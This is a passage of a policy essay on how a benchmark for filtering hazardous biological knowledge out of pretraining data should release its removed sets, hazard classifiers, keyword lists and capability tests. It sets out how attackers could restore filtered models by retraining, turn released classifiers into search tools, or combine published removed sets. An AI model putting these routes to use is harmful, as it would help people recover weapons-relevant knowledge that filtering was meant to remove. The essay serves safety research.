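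The recipe for rebuilding the removed set has one restricted input, the 24,453 expert-selected papers, which WMDP provides to people who register. Anyone who can follow the recipe exactly therefore already has a smaller and better collection than the one they would rebuild, so withholding the removed set probably prevented very little harm. It probably hindered researchers little too, since they can compare the models without it. Withholding the removed set would matter more for a benchmark whose expert labels were secret, because the published recipe would then be missing its main input.

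### Coarse and precise sets

How much a set of documents reveals depends heavily on its size. Filtering removed 8.42% of the first pool's 409,935,485 documents, or about 34.5 million. The expert-selected collection of 24,453 papers is about 1,400 times smaller. At a minute per document, a person could look through the papers in about ten working weeks, but would need 66 years of nonstop reading to get through the removed set.

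Most of the removed set also seems harmless. The researchers printed a few randomly chosen documents that even their two-stage filter had removed, including a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a cancelled basketball tournament and some sentences to translate into French. They report that the blocklist finds 98% of proxy documents and that 44% to 58% of the documents it flags are proxy documents. But they measured those rates on test collections in which more than a third of the documents were proxy documents. The share is far lower on the open web, so a much larger share of what the blocklist flags there must be wrongly flagged. If one web page in 1,000 were a proxy document (an invented figure), only about 1.2% of the removed set would be proxy documents.

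A coarse set gives less protection against retraining, because the harmless documents raise the cost of training but nobody has to read them. Training one of these 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 15,600 H100-hours, or roughly $62,000 at the same price. At that rate, one pass through the removed set would cost about $5,000, compared with $57,000 for the whole pool and $50 for the test with the expert papers. These figures assume documents of average length, and nobody has shown that the $5,000 run would restore what the filter removed. They suggest that a coarse set would save a poorly funded attacker a lot of money but make little difference to a state.

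A competition creates a further problem because it produces many removed sets for the same pool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 documents in a pool of 100 million are hazardous, and that each team's filter removes 98% of them along with 8% of everything else. One team's removed set contains about 8 million documents, of which 0.24% are hazardous. If three teams publish their removed sets and their filters' mistakes are independent, only about 70,000 documents appear in all three, and 27% of those are hazardous. The overlap between real filters would reveal less, because they make many of the same mistakes, such as removing harmless pandemic news. An organiser who judges each entry on its own will still underestimate how much someone could learn by combining them.

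### The protein-model study

Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and several other institutions, ran the best test of what happens when an attacker has the entire removed set. They used protein language models, which learn from chains of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from words. During training, the model learns to predict amino acids that have been hidden from it. Biologists use such models to estimate, for example, how a mutation would affect a protein.

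The researchers removed viral proteins from a public database of about 50 million sequences, using nested tiers. The widest tier they excluded from training covered all viral proteins and their close relatives, 2.36 million sequences. The narrower tiers covered all viral proteins (434,907 sequences), those from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms (130,503), and those from viruses that infect people (55,929). They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, but used only the two widest tiers at the largest size.

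Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The damage grew with model size, and removing the small, well-chosen set of sequences in the narrow tier caused most of it. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many sequences increased the damage only about 1.6-fold. The extra weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* showed a similar pattern.

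Maiwald and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences and counted a model as recovered once it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. At 3 billion parameters, recovering the ability to predict missing amino acids took 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79. Recovering the average score for predicting mutations took less than half as much computing. The cost rose steeply with model size, from under 15 cents for the two smallest models to around $15 at 650 million parameters, under the same pricing assumptions. They think cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. That is possible, but a hundred times the cost at 3 billion parameters would still be less than $8,000.

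After training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, the largest filtered model made up 63% of its original shortfall in predicting viral mutations. An unfiltered model given the same training also improved and stayed ahead. The filtered model's recovery is less encouraging than the Wikipedia result because it means that permitted data from a neighbouring subject can sometimes help an attacker restore part of the ability that filtering removed.

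### How far protein sequences resemble text

Protein models and ordinary language models both learn by predicting missing pieces of a sequence, and experiments on both have found that filtering does more damage as models grow. However, Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their original training to recover, and they note that *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* did not find this for text. The protein results are therefore not a reliable guide to how much training it would take to restore a large text model.

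Knowledge is also more redundant in text than in protein data. A fact about biology may appear in a paper, a lecture and a forum post, and a text model may infer it from related facts. The protein models' predictions for a family of viruses depended heavily on seeing that family in training, and filtering out other families had little effect on those predictions. Text filters therefore have to block more ways of learning the same fact. For the same reason, an attacker restoring a text model's knowledge might need fewer of the removed documents, although neither study tested this.

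The tests also differ. Maiwald and colleagues mainly scored the protein models on predicting sequences, the same task used in retraining, while the text models had to answer exam questions about papers they had been trained on. The protein models also got proportionally more retraining, about 0.4% of their original training compared with less than 0.06% for the text models. Either difference might explain why one group recovered fully and the other didn't.

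The most important difference for an organiser is that protein sequences are already labeled. Each database entry names the organism, so a program can collect every viral sequence with a few rules. Maiwald and colleagues therefore leave the cost of finding and selecting data out of their $79 figure, and warn that this omission may not be reasonable for other kinds of data. Nobody has sorted the web this way, and doing so is probably the larger part of an attacker's costs. Publishing precise labels for text would do the sorting for everyone and make restoring a filtered text model more like restoring a protein model.

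Their release decisions were nearly the opposite of EleutherAI's. They withheld the trained models, the removed sequences and the retraining code, but their appendix gives the rules that define each tier in terms of public databases. A competent bioinformatician could rebuild the removed sets from those rules, so withholding the sequences protects very little. I don't think publishing the rules was careless, because the hazardous sequences were already in the databases and other researchers need the rules to check the result.

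### Formats for releasing labels

An organiser who doesn't want to publish labeled text can choose among several reduced formats, some of which are much less safe than they look. The table assumes that the text pool is public, as it would be in a benchmark modelled on DCLM.

| Format | What researchers could do with it | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Full text with labels | Train filters, count their mistakes and inspect them | Everything, ready for retraining |
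| Document identifiers | The same, after looking up each document | The same as full text |
| Hashes | The same, after hashing the pool | The same as full text |
| Coarse tiers | Train rough filters and compare how much they remove | A smaller pool to search, and more if tiers or entries overlap |
| Synthetic examples | Train filters that may miss real documents | The topics, and any correct facts in the examples |
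| No labels, only counts and error rates | Compare filters that the organiser has scored | The size of the problem and its broad subject |

Releasing identifiers instead of the text offers almost no protection. *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, which describes EleutherAI's pool, shows that every entry has an identifier, a web address and the full text, so anyone with a list of identifiers can look up the documents. The download is about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Releasing only identifiers does avoid making another copy of the text, which may help with copyright.

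Publishing hashes instead of text doesn't hide which documents in the pool were labeled hazardous. A hash function turns a document into a short code that nobody can work backwards from, but anyone can hash all 410 million documents in the pool and see which codes match. The text comes to 2.2 terabytes, so this would take less than 40 minutes at an illustrative speed of one gigabyte per second. The organiser could prevent this by mixing a secret key into the function, but then researchers couldn't compute the codes either and would have to ask the organiser about each document. Hashes do protect documents that aren't in any public collection, because an attacker has no copies to hash.

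Coarse tiers reduce the risk more than either of these, provided that the organiser publishes only one. If the organiser publishes two nested tiers, anyone can compare them to learn which documents the organiser considers worse. A numerical score for each document reveals even more, because readers can choose their own cutoff. In the final stage of training, *Deep Ignorance* used the same classifier with different cutoffs for its weak and extra weak filters, which removed about 5% and 2% of documents respectively. Publishing the classifier's scores would let readers reconstruct both sets of removed documents and every set in between.

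More detailed labels are even more hazardous than yes-or-no labels, which only identify a page as relevant. A category also shows what the page is relevant to, and highlighted passages let a reader skip the rest of it. An expert's comment explaining why a page is dangerous may be more hazardous than the page itself, and I can't think of a comparison of filters that would need to publish one.

Synthetic examples, which a model writes to resemble the hazardous documents, carry the same knowledge as the originals if they are accurate. The lectures and exams that EleutherAI's researchers generated from the expert papers were meant to keep the content, so they would be no safer to publish. Deliberately false examples might be harmless, but the organiser would have no easy way to show it. In an attempt to make filtered models harder to restore, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the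 expert papers with false information, in one subtle and one obvious version, and trained the models on the results. This often raised the models' scores on the proxy questions. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models guess better without teaching them correct facts. They may well be right, but then scores on the usual test could rise even if a synthetic set was harmless. A filter trained on false documents might also learn to recognise the style of the model that wrote them.

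The most cautious choice is to publish no labels and report only how much each filter removed and how often it was wrong. Outsiders then can't check the labels for mistakes, which was also the problem with keeping the botulinum sequence secret. Publishing a sample of documents that filters removed by mistake, once a person has confirmed that they are harmless, would partly solve this. Other researchers can learn a lot about a blocklist's flaws from the oil report and the basketball tournament, which are of no use to an attacker. The release should be only a sample because, if the removed set is also published, anyone could use a complete list of mistakes to identify the correctly removed documents.

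An organiser who keeps the labels private also needs fewer of them, because testing a filter takes far fewer labelled documents than training one. EleutherAI trained its classifier on almost 200,000 documents. If a filter catches 98% of hazardous documents, a random sample of 500 of them is enough to estimate that rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. Teams could train their filters on labels for a less dangerous subject, and the organiser could test the finished filters on 500 documents that never leave its own computers.

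## Releasing trained hazard classifiers and keyword lists

An organiser who keeps the labels private may still want to publish a classifier trained on them, so that other developers can filter their own data. Although the file contains weights and no documents, publishing it is less safe than it looks, because anyone who runs the classifier on a public pool of text gets a new set of labels, with some mistakes.

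### How a classifier scores a document

A hazard classifier usually consists of a small language model followed by a simple formula. The language model turns a document into several hundred numbers, and documents about similar subjects get similar numbers. The formula multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the hazardous examples score high and the harmless ones score low. The developer then chooses a threshold, and the filter removes every document that scores above it.

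A classifier's score isn't necessarily a probability. *Deep Ignorance* split long documents into chunks, because its classifier could read only 8,192 tokens at a time, and in one version removed a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105. That threshold is just the setting that removed about 5% of the data for the final stage of training, and a score of 0.0105 doesn't mean a document had a 1% chance of being hazardous.

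A good classifier can be very small. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained classifiers to pick out the medical parts of a text. It compared them by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of what it should and flags little else. A pair of 61-million-parameter models scored 0.88, while ModernBERT-Large, the 395-million-parameter model underneath the *Deep Ignorance* classifier, scored 0.81.

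The same scores work for searching, because someone looking for hazardous documents can keep the ones above the threshold and ignore the rest.

### The enrichment formula

A classifier's usefulness for searching depends on three numbers. The prevalence, p, is the share of documents in the pool that are hazardous. The recall, r, is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless documents that it flags.

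Out of the whole pool, a share rp is hazardous and flagged, and a share f(1 − p) is harmless and flagged. The precision, or the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, is therefore

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Someone who opened documents at random would find hazardous ones at the rate p. Dividing the precision by p gives the enrichment, which is how many times more common hazardous documents are among the flagged ones than in the pool:

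enrichment = precision / p = r / (rp + f(1 − p))

The denominator of the last fraction is the share of the pool that the classifier flags, so enrichment is recall divided by that share. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical classifiers, each with a recall of 0.9, and a pool of 100 million documents, of which 1 in 10,000 is hazardous.

| | f = 1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 |
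| Harmless documents flagged | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 47% |
| Enrichment | 89-fold | 4,700-fold |

The two classifiers catch the same number of hazardous documents, so filtering with either should keep the knowledge out of a model about equally well. But a person would have to read 112 of the documents flagged by the first classifier to find a hazardous one, and only about two of those flagged by the second. Nearly all of the difference comes from false positives. Raising the first classifier's recall from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase its enrichment by only 10%, while cutting its false positives by 90% would increase it about ninefold.

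A competition that rewards precision therefore makes its winning entries the most useful ones for finding hazardous documents. A benchmark that scores general ability also rewards precision somewhat, even if it doesn't measure precision directly, because wrongly deleted documents might have taught the model something. The organiser can weaken this incentive by giving no extra credit for removing less than, say, 5% of the pool. A filter with a recall of 0.9 that removes 5% has an enrichment of only 18. This limit may do little harm, since filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much, according to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*.

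Such a rule limits only what the filter removes. Someone with the classifier's weights could still raise the threshold and use the classifier to search for hazardous documents. Unlike a filter, which has to catch nearly everything, a search can miss most of the hazardous documents as long as the top few thousand results are good. If a stricter threshold lowered recall to 0.3 and the false-positive rate to 0.001%, precision would rise to 75%. Reviewers should therefore check a classifier's precision at both the submitted threshold and the strictest useful one.

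The *Deep Ignorance* filters fall far short of the values in the table's second column. The blocklist's 98% recall and 8.42% removal rate give an enrichment of about 12, if recall was as high on the open web as in tests. The "extra weak" filter removed 0.94% of the pool, so its enrichment couldn't exceed about 106 even with perfect recall.

Published tests are often too small to distinguish between the table's two classifiers. Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about developing nuclear weapons, with help from the US National Nuclear Security Administration. In a preliminary test, it caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, had no false positives, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that only about 27% of the prompts were harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300, so probably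 about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless prompts would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 80. In live use, Anthropic's classifier did wrongly flag some conversations about events in the Middle East.

An organiser can measure much lower false-positive rates without any hazardous material, because almost all web pages are harmless. If a classifier flags 190 pages in a random sample of a million, its false-positive rate is unlikely to be much above 0.02%, and a reviewer can read all 190 to count the mistakes.

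### Anthropic's filtering study

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public comparison of ways to build a hazard classifier. It tests five basic methods, some in more than one version, for identifying information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last column of the table is inferred from how each method works, since the post doesn't offer any of the classifiers for download.

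| Method | How it scores a document | What a release would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained on labeled harmful and harmless text, gives a score | A fast detector |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the document and a set of written rules about what is harmful | The written rules |
| Holdout loss | Two models predict the text, and it counts as harmful if the one that has seen harmful documents does much better | Possibly a model trained on harmful text |
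| fastText | A very simple model weighs the words and pairs of neighbouring words | Something close to a keyword list with weights |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely the text mentions names on a list | The list |

The team had no labeled documents to test these on, so it had models write some. For the harmless documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For the harmful ones, a version of the same model without refusal training answered questions from WMDP. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The team didn't score the named-entity list this way because it covers only some kinds of harm.

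A classifier with an F1 of 0.94 on a test like this would be less precise on a web crawl, where harmful documents are much rarer. If half the test documents were harmful and the classifier made equal numbers of both kinds of mistake (the post gives neither figure), it wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. If 1 in 10,000 documents in a crawl were harmful, the flagged set would contain harmful documents at about 16 times the crawl's overall rate. A stricter threshold would raise that ratio.

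Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have been too expensive, so Chen and colleagues used the fine-tuned classifier for the full scan. They also tried adding the prompted classifier as a second step alongside the fine-tuned one. The resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data, which was unexpected given the test scores. Adding the named-entity list made no consistent difference. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the ones its models wrote, and that it is hard to define in a prompt what counts as harmful. Anyone choosing a classifier here from a benchmark that measured only F1 on model-written documents would have chosen the wrong one.

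For the main result, the researchers trained pairs of medium-sized models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both had the same number of training examples. With a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy (2.9 of 8.7 points). Performance on general knowledge, code, prose and ordinary science didn't get significantly worse, and the results for mathematics were noisy. The team chose among its filters after comparing them on these same questions, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

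Anthropic's post explains the methods, gives the F1 scores and the trade-off between safety and usefulness at different thresholds, and refers to an example of the written rules. It does not release weights, labels or a list of names. The published information probably gives an attacker very little, but without the classifier, outsiders can't run it on EleutherAI's public pool, which would be the most direct way to check why Anthropic's filter had less effect than EleutherAI's.

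### What a searcher could use instead

A 4,700-fold enrichment is less alarming than it would be if people had to open web pages at random, because they can already use search engines. With invented figures, if 1 in 10,000 web pages is relevant and so are three of the first ten results for a well-chosen query, the search engine provides 3,000-fold enrichment without anyone downloading a crawl.

The search engine has low recall. A person might find a few dozen good pages before the results deteriorate, while the classifiers in the table each find 9,000. A released classifier would mostly help someone retrain a filtered open-weight model, which takes that many pages, because a person who only wants to read about the subject rarely needs so many.

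Language models can already do much of this sorting. The highest F1 in Anthropic's comparison came from an ordinary 2024 model given written instructions, and anyone can now download more capable open-weight models. Using one to read an entire crawl is still expensive, but it can label a sample for training a small classifier, as Llama did for *Deep Ignorance*. The paper estimates that labeling the sample, generating extra examples and training the classifier took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. At the speed the project's H100 chips reached in training, that is around 90 chip-hours, or less than $400 at $4 an hour. Generating text uses chips less efficiently, so the actual cost was probably several times higher, but still small.

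That figure leaves out the expert-selected papers, which may matter more than the computing. The failure of Anthropic's two-step filter shows that a prompted model can do well on artificial documents but badly on real ones. A classifier trained on good expert labels might therefore find documents that a language model with a homemade prompt would miss.

How much a released classifier adds depends on where its labels came from. If a public model produced them, anyone with that model can build a similar classifier, so the release saves them perhaps a week of work. If experts wrote them in private, the release lets anyone apply the experts' judgement to any text, including text the experts never saw. No study seems to have compared a hazard classifier with a search engine or a 2026 model as a way of finding documents. A study could do this harmlessly by having volunteers collect medical pages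 with each tool and counting the good pages they find per hour.

### Keyword lists

A keyword list is a cruder search tool than a classifier, but a person can read it and learn what worries its compilers. Experts' worries have guided malicious actors before. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. They also say that when Western powers publicly renounced such weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful.

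How much a keyword list reveals depends on who made it and how. The researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* used Llama to pick the terms for their blocklist, and kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in the expert-selected papers rather than in general biology. Many of the entries are ordinary laboratory vocabulary, and the list reveals little about what any particular expert fears. A list of 50 names that specialists had chosen by hand would reveal much more, and adding a weight to each name would be worse still, because it would show which ones the specialists fear most. The team behind WMDP has not shared its blocklist.

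The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them taken down, keeps a restricted list of the terms and codes that offenders use. According to IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, it shares this list with member organisations and tests additions every month. More than 200 members used its services in 2025. IWF checks that the terms lead to criminal material, which makes the list more accurate for moderators but would also help offenders find that material if the list leaked. Secrecy probably protects this list better than it would protect a list of scientific terms, because offenders' codes are obscure and change often, while scientific terms are permanently available in textbooks.

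Experts can also write a list so that it can be shared. The NNSA gave Anthropic a set of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and prepared it at a classification level that let the company's staff see it. A benchmark's experts could similarly list broad subjects and leave out the specific names that concern them most.

Publishing hashes of the terms would not hide them, since anyone could hash a scientific dictionary and look for matches.

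### What the weights might reveal, and the toxicity precedent

A classifier's weights might also retain some of its training text. The danger is clearest in the holdout-loss method. In one version, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on harmful documents to predict their text, so releasing it would give people a model trained to produce what the filter was meant to remove. Someone should be able to recover much less text from a classifier that outputs only a score, though no filtering study seems to have tested this. An organiser who doesn't want to rely on that assumption can train the released version on documents that are already public.

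A developer may also use the same classifier to screen a live model's conversations, and publishing it would help people get past that screen. The benchmark should therefore use a separate classifier.

The best-known case of someone reversing a safety model comes from drug discovery. Researchers at a small company had software that generated candidate drug molecules and penalised those that a model predicted to be toxic. For a 2021 Swiss government conference on threats from new chemistry and biology, they made the software reward predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours, on the company's own server, it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents that were not in its training data. The researchers had built toxicity models for years and wrote that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them. They left details of the method out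 of the published account, although the reviewers saw them.

This case illustrates how little work it takes to make a detector search for the hazards it was built to screen out, but it is a weaker guide to what a repurposed document classifier could do. The company's software generated new molecules, while a classifier only ranks existing text. The toxicity model was also built to predict a physical effect, whereas a hazard classifier measures how closely a text resembles its training examples, so it may give a confident but wrong account of a dangerous technique the same score as a correct one.

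The document classifier is in one respect the more worrying of the two, because anyone who finds documents with it can immediately read them or retrain a model on them. Nobody made or tested the 40,000 molecules, or even checked whether a chemist could make them, so most of the work of causing harm remained.

### Ways to release a classifier

The options differ in how much they help other developers and in whether the organiser can change its mind.

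| Option | What researchers could do | What a searcher would gain | Can the organiser withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Filter their own data, find mistakes and improve the classifier | A search tool with an adjustable threshold | No |
| Training recipe only | Rebuild it, if they have suitable labels | Little, unless they have similar labels | No |
| Rate-limited scoring service | Check samples of text | Answers about some pages, and labels for training a copy | Yes |
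| Deliberately coarse version | Filter their own data, losing more harmless text | A large pile of mostly harmless documents | No |
| Accuracy curves only | Compare classifiers they can't run | Almost nothing | No, but there is little to withdraw |

Publishing only the training recipe protects a classifier as long as its labels are hard to obtain, but EleutherAI's were not. If a classifier were trained on private expert labels, outsiders could use the recipe to study the method on a harmless subject but could not rebuild the original.

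DNA synthesis companies already use a scoring service, SecureDNA, that checks orders for custom DNA against a secret database of hazards. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes the service and gives as one reason for secrecy that a public list could make emerging threats credible. The system cuts each order into short pieces, turns each piece into a code and looks for exact matches in the database. The codes depend on a secret key, which the system splits among several servers so that no single server holds it. The servers also limit how many codes a customer can compute, which stops anyone from reconstructing the database by trying all possible sequences. In a trial on 67 million base pairs of real orders, every gene the system would have refused was closely related to the hazard it matched.

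Keeping such a system secure takes continuing work. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in SecureDNA that could have let an attacker get around its rate limits (*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*). A later version of SecureDNA fixed it.

A classifier is harder to protect this way. SecureDNA looks for exact matches, so it can compare codes without seeing the order, but a classifier has to read the document. Rate limits also work less well. At 10,000 documents a day, for example, a team would need 27 years to filter a pool of 100 million, so the service would be useful only for checking samples. Yet the same limit would let someone collect 75,000 labels in about eight days, as many as EleutherAI's researchers got from Llama for their own classifier. An organiser who offers a scoring service should therefore cap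 each user's total documents as well as the daily number, and return only a yes or no. Running the teams' filters on the organiser's own machines avoids the need to let anyone query a classifier on this scale.

A coarse classifier is the most promising compromise for developers who need something they can run themselves. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that a classifier with poor precision can still make a good filter if its threshold is low enough to catch nearly everything and the model being trained is large enough to learn what it needs from the remaining text. The researchers tested this on models of up to 521 million parameters, and the more aggressive filters made the models somewhat worse at everything. This loss in performance would affect a small developer more than a large one.

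The organiser should make the classifier coarse by training it on a broader subject, such as all of virology, so that it can't tell the worrying documents from harmless ones on related topics. Lowering the threshold on a precise classifier gives no protection, because users can raise it again. Adding random errors to the labels is also a bad idea, since the same study found that even a small increase in random mistakes made filtering much less effective.

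Someone might still try to improve a coarse classifier by training a stronger model on its output. In the medical experiments, this worked for classifiers that label individual tokens but not for those that label whole documents, where the stronger model consistently did worse than the weak one it learned from. The experiments used small models and a harmless subject, but the result favours releasing a document-level classifier rather than a token-level one.

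Accuracy curves show how recall changes as a filter removes more of the pool. They are enough to rank the entries, and readers can use them to calculate each entry's enrichment without getting the filter itself. The organiser could reasonably publish curves for every entry, but weights only for classifiers that are coarse or that learned from labels anyone could make. The organiser should withhold the weights of a precise classifier trained on private expert labels.

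## Releasing detailed capability tests and their scores

The organiser has to test the trained model with capability probes to find out whether a filter worked. A few hundred of these questions are probably too little text to restore what the filter removed. But experts choose the questions for their importance and difficulty, and some of the answers may not be written down anywhere else.

### Questions, answers and rubrics

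Probes generally reveal more as they get closer to real work.

| Type of probe | What the question reveals | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice fact | A topic, and the right answer among a few wrong ones | Which option is right |
| Troubleshooting question | A problem that stops trained people | The cause or the remedy |
| Open-ended protocol | A job that someone would have to do | A rubric, or marking scheme, listing what a good plan contains |
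| Agent task, which a model carries out with software tools | The job in working detail, with its files | A finished product, such as a program that runs |

This order is only a rule of thumb, because a multiple-choice question about a well-chosen detail can reveal more than an agent task about routine laboratory work.

Withholding the answers to multiple-choice questions protects little, because each question lists the right option and a good model can usually pick it out. If a public model gets 90% of 1,000 such questions right (an invented figure), someone who has only the questions can use it to get about 900 correct answers, though they won't know which of its answers are wrong.

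The answer to an agent task can be a working tool. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on biology tasks that include programming laboratory robots. SecureBio, the non-profit behind it, describes a laboratory follow-up in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*. Researchers ran a script three times, and it assembled the DNA correctly each time. SecureBio cautions that the test covers only a small part of what an attacker would need.

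A rubric for an open-ended question can give away the answer even when the question reveals nothing. For example, if a question asks how to bake sourdough at high altitude, the rubric might award three points for shortening the rise, two for adding water and one for changing the oven temperature. Anyone who reads it learns the method and which parts an expert thinks matter most.

A rubric also lets people without expertise check a model's advice. Someone retraining an open-weight model could use the rubric, but not the questions alone, to score each version automatically and keep the best one.

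An answer key's usefulness depends on what people can get from the available models. Each question in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025 by Jasper Götting, Pedro Medeiros and colleagues, describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialties, and that the best model at the time scored 43.8% on the whole test. The key would therefore have given more correct answers than either. As models improve, the key remains useful only for the questions they still get wrong.

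### What a set of questions gives away

A set of questions can show which steps experts find hardest, even without the answers. For VCT, 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions. SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web, and 322 remained after review and editing. SecureBio says these cover the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance. That coverage makes VCT a good test, but it would also make the list useful to someone planning a project.

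The number of questions about each stage of a procedure is also informative. Suppose a procedure has ten stages and a test has 300 questions about it. If 90 questions concern one stage, instead of the 30 an even split would give, readers can guess that the experts expect people to get stuck there. An organiser can prevent this by fixing the number of questions per stage before anyone writes them. Publishing human scores for each question would undo this precaution, because readers could see from the scores which stages are difficult.

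*ABC-Bench* recommends that a test's tasks match individual steps on a path to harm, so that the results together indicate whether a model could manage the whole path. It also recommends minimising information hazards. Test designers can't fully satisfy both recommendations, because a complete set of such tasks outlines the path. A test that follows the first recommendation closely is therefore a poor candidate for publication.

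A filtering benchmark has less need for questions that follow the order in which someone would use hazardous knowledge. It compares how much of that knowledge different filters removed, and questions scattered across a subject can measure this.

### How the makers of four tests handled release

VCT and three later projects vary in their release policies. SecureBio's BioTIER, introduced in a paper of the same name (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), measures whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. The companies Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group wrote a set of prompts about bacterial weapons for their Biothreat Benchmark Generation project. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team produced the prompts, and part III of the series (Ackerman,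 Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of them on one model. BioRiskEval, introduced in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), tests models trained on DNA rather than text.

| Test | Size | Made public | Withheld | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 questions at launch | Methods and scores | The dataset, except from safety teams, regulators and academic researchers in the field | Sensitive methods, and the risk that models train on the test |
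| BioTIER | 542 prompts | Categories, sample prompts, and scores for 52 named models | The full set, except on request, and the name of the weakest topic | Safety |
| Biothreat Benchmark Generation | 1,010 prompts | Method, grading scales and results | The tested model's name, and the dataset until a hazard review | The model refused so little that naming it could be a hazard |
| BioRiskEval | 10.2 million viral sequences, 156,178 mutations and 369 virulence records | Sources, methods and results | Nothing mentioned | All the data and code were already public |

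The access policy for VCT comes from *Latest from the FMF*, an undated update by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the test. The reasons in the table come from an FAQ that SecureBio wrote for contributors to what appears to be the same project. In the FAQ, SecureBio wrote that the test would "not be open access". SecureBio also left a small amount of virology out of VCT because it judged the material too hazardous, so a leak of the whole test would not expose that material.

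BioTIER avoids the problem of the answer key by not needing one. Three small models check only whether each response contains the substance of what the user asked for, not whether it is correct. They agreed about 96% of the time. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* offers the prompts to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers through a gated request process.

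This scoring method doesn't suit a filtering benchmark, because a filtered model that knows nothing about a subject may still give a confident wrong answer, which BioTIER would count as a failure to refuse. BioTIER's categories are more useful here than its scores. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing the most dangerous of their three tiers from pretraining data, so an organiser could use that tier to define what a filter should catch.

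The Biothreat Benchmark Generation team also omitted an answer key, but its prompts ask for long answers that someone has to judge. Ackerman and colleagues included real high-risk pathogens because models may know different things about them than about safer substitutes, and argued that leaving out the answers made including them less hazardous. Another version of the dataset replaces each pathogen's name with a placeholder.

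Grading without an answer key took a lot of expert time. Fifteen experts each rated 200 to 400 responses on five scales, which makes 3,000 to 6,000 sets of ratings for one model. A competition with 20 entries would need up to 120,000. The ratings also create a new hazard, because a response that several experts have marked as accurate and complete is as useful as an entry in an answer key. The organiser would have to guard the rated responses as carefully as a rubric.

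BioRiskEval has the most open policy. Bostrom's warning about attention hazards applies to any claim that a release is safe because its contents were already public, but other researchers had already assembled most of the material in BioRiskEval. The sequences come from a public repository that tags each virus by host, and the mutation data come from an existing collection.

The findings are more sensitive than the data. Wei and colleagues studied Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect complex organisms from its training data. They retrained it for 28.9 H100-hours, which would cost about $116 at $4 an hour. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model trained without the filtering. Fitting a simple formula to the model's internal activity, without retraining it, gave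 nearly the same correlation, 0.159.

Publishing this result shows attackers that the filter is easy to get around, but it also warns developers who might have relied on it. The result is more useful to the developers, because the restored ability was of little practical use. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, put the correlation at around 0.2 and call it far too low for reliable malicious use.

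### Scores as a separate release

An organiser who keeps every test question private still has to decide whether to publish the scores. A malicious actor could use a ranking of open-weight models by hazardous knowledge to choose which one to download. Withholding the ranking would also prevent customers, regulators and researchers from seeing which models have the most hazardous knowledge.

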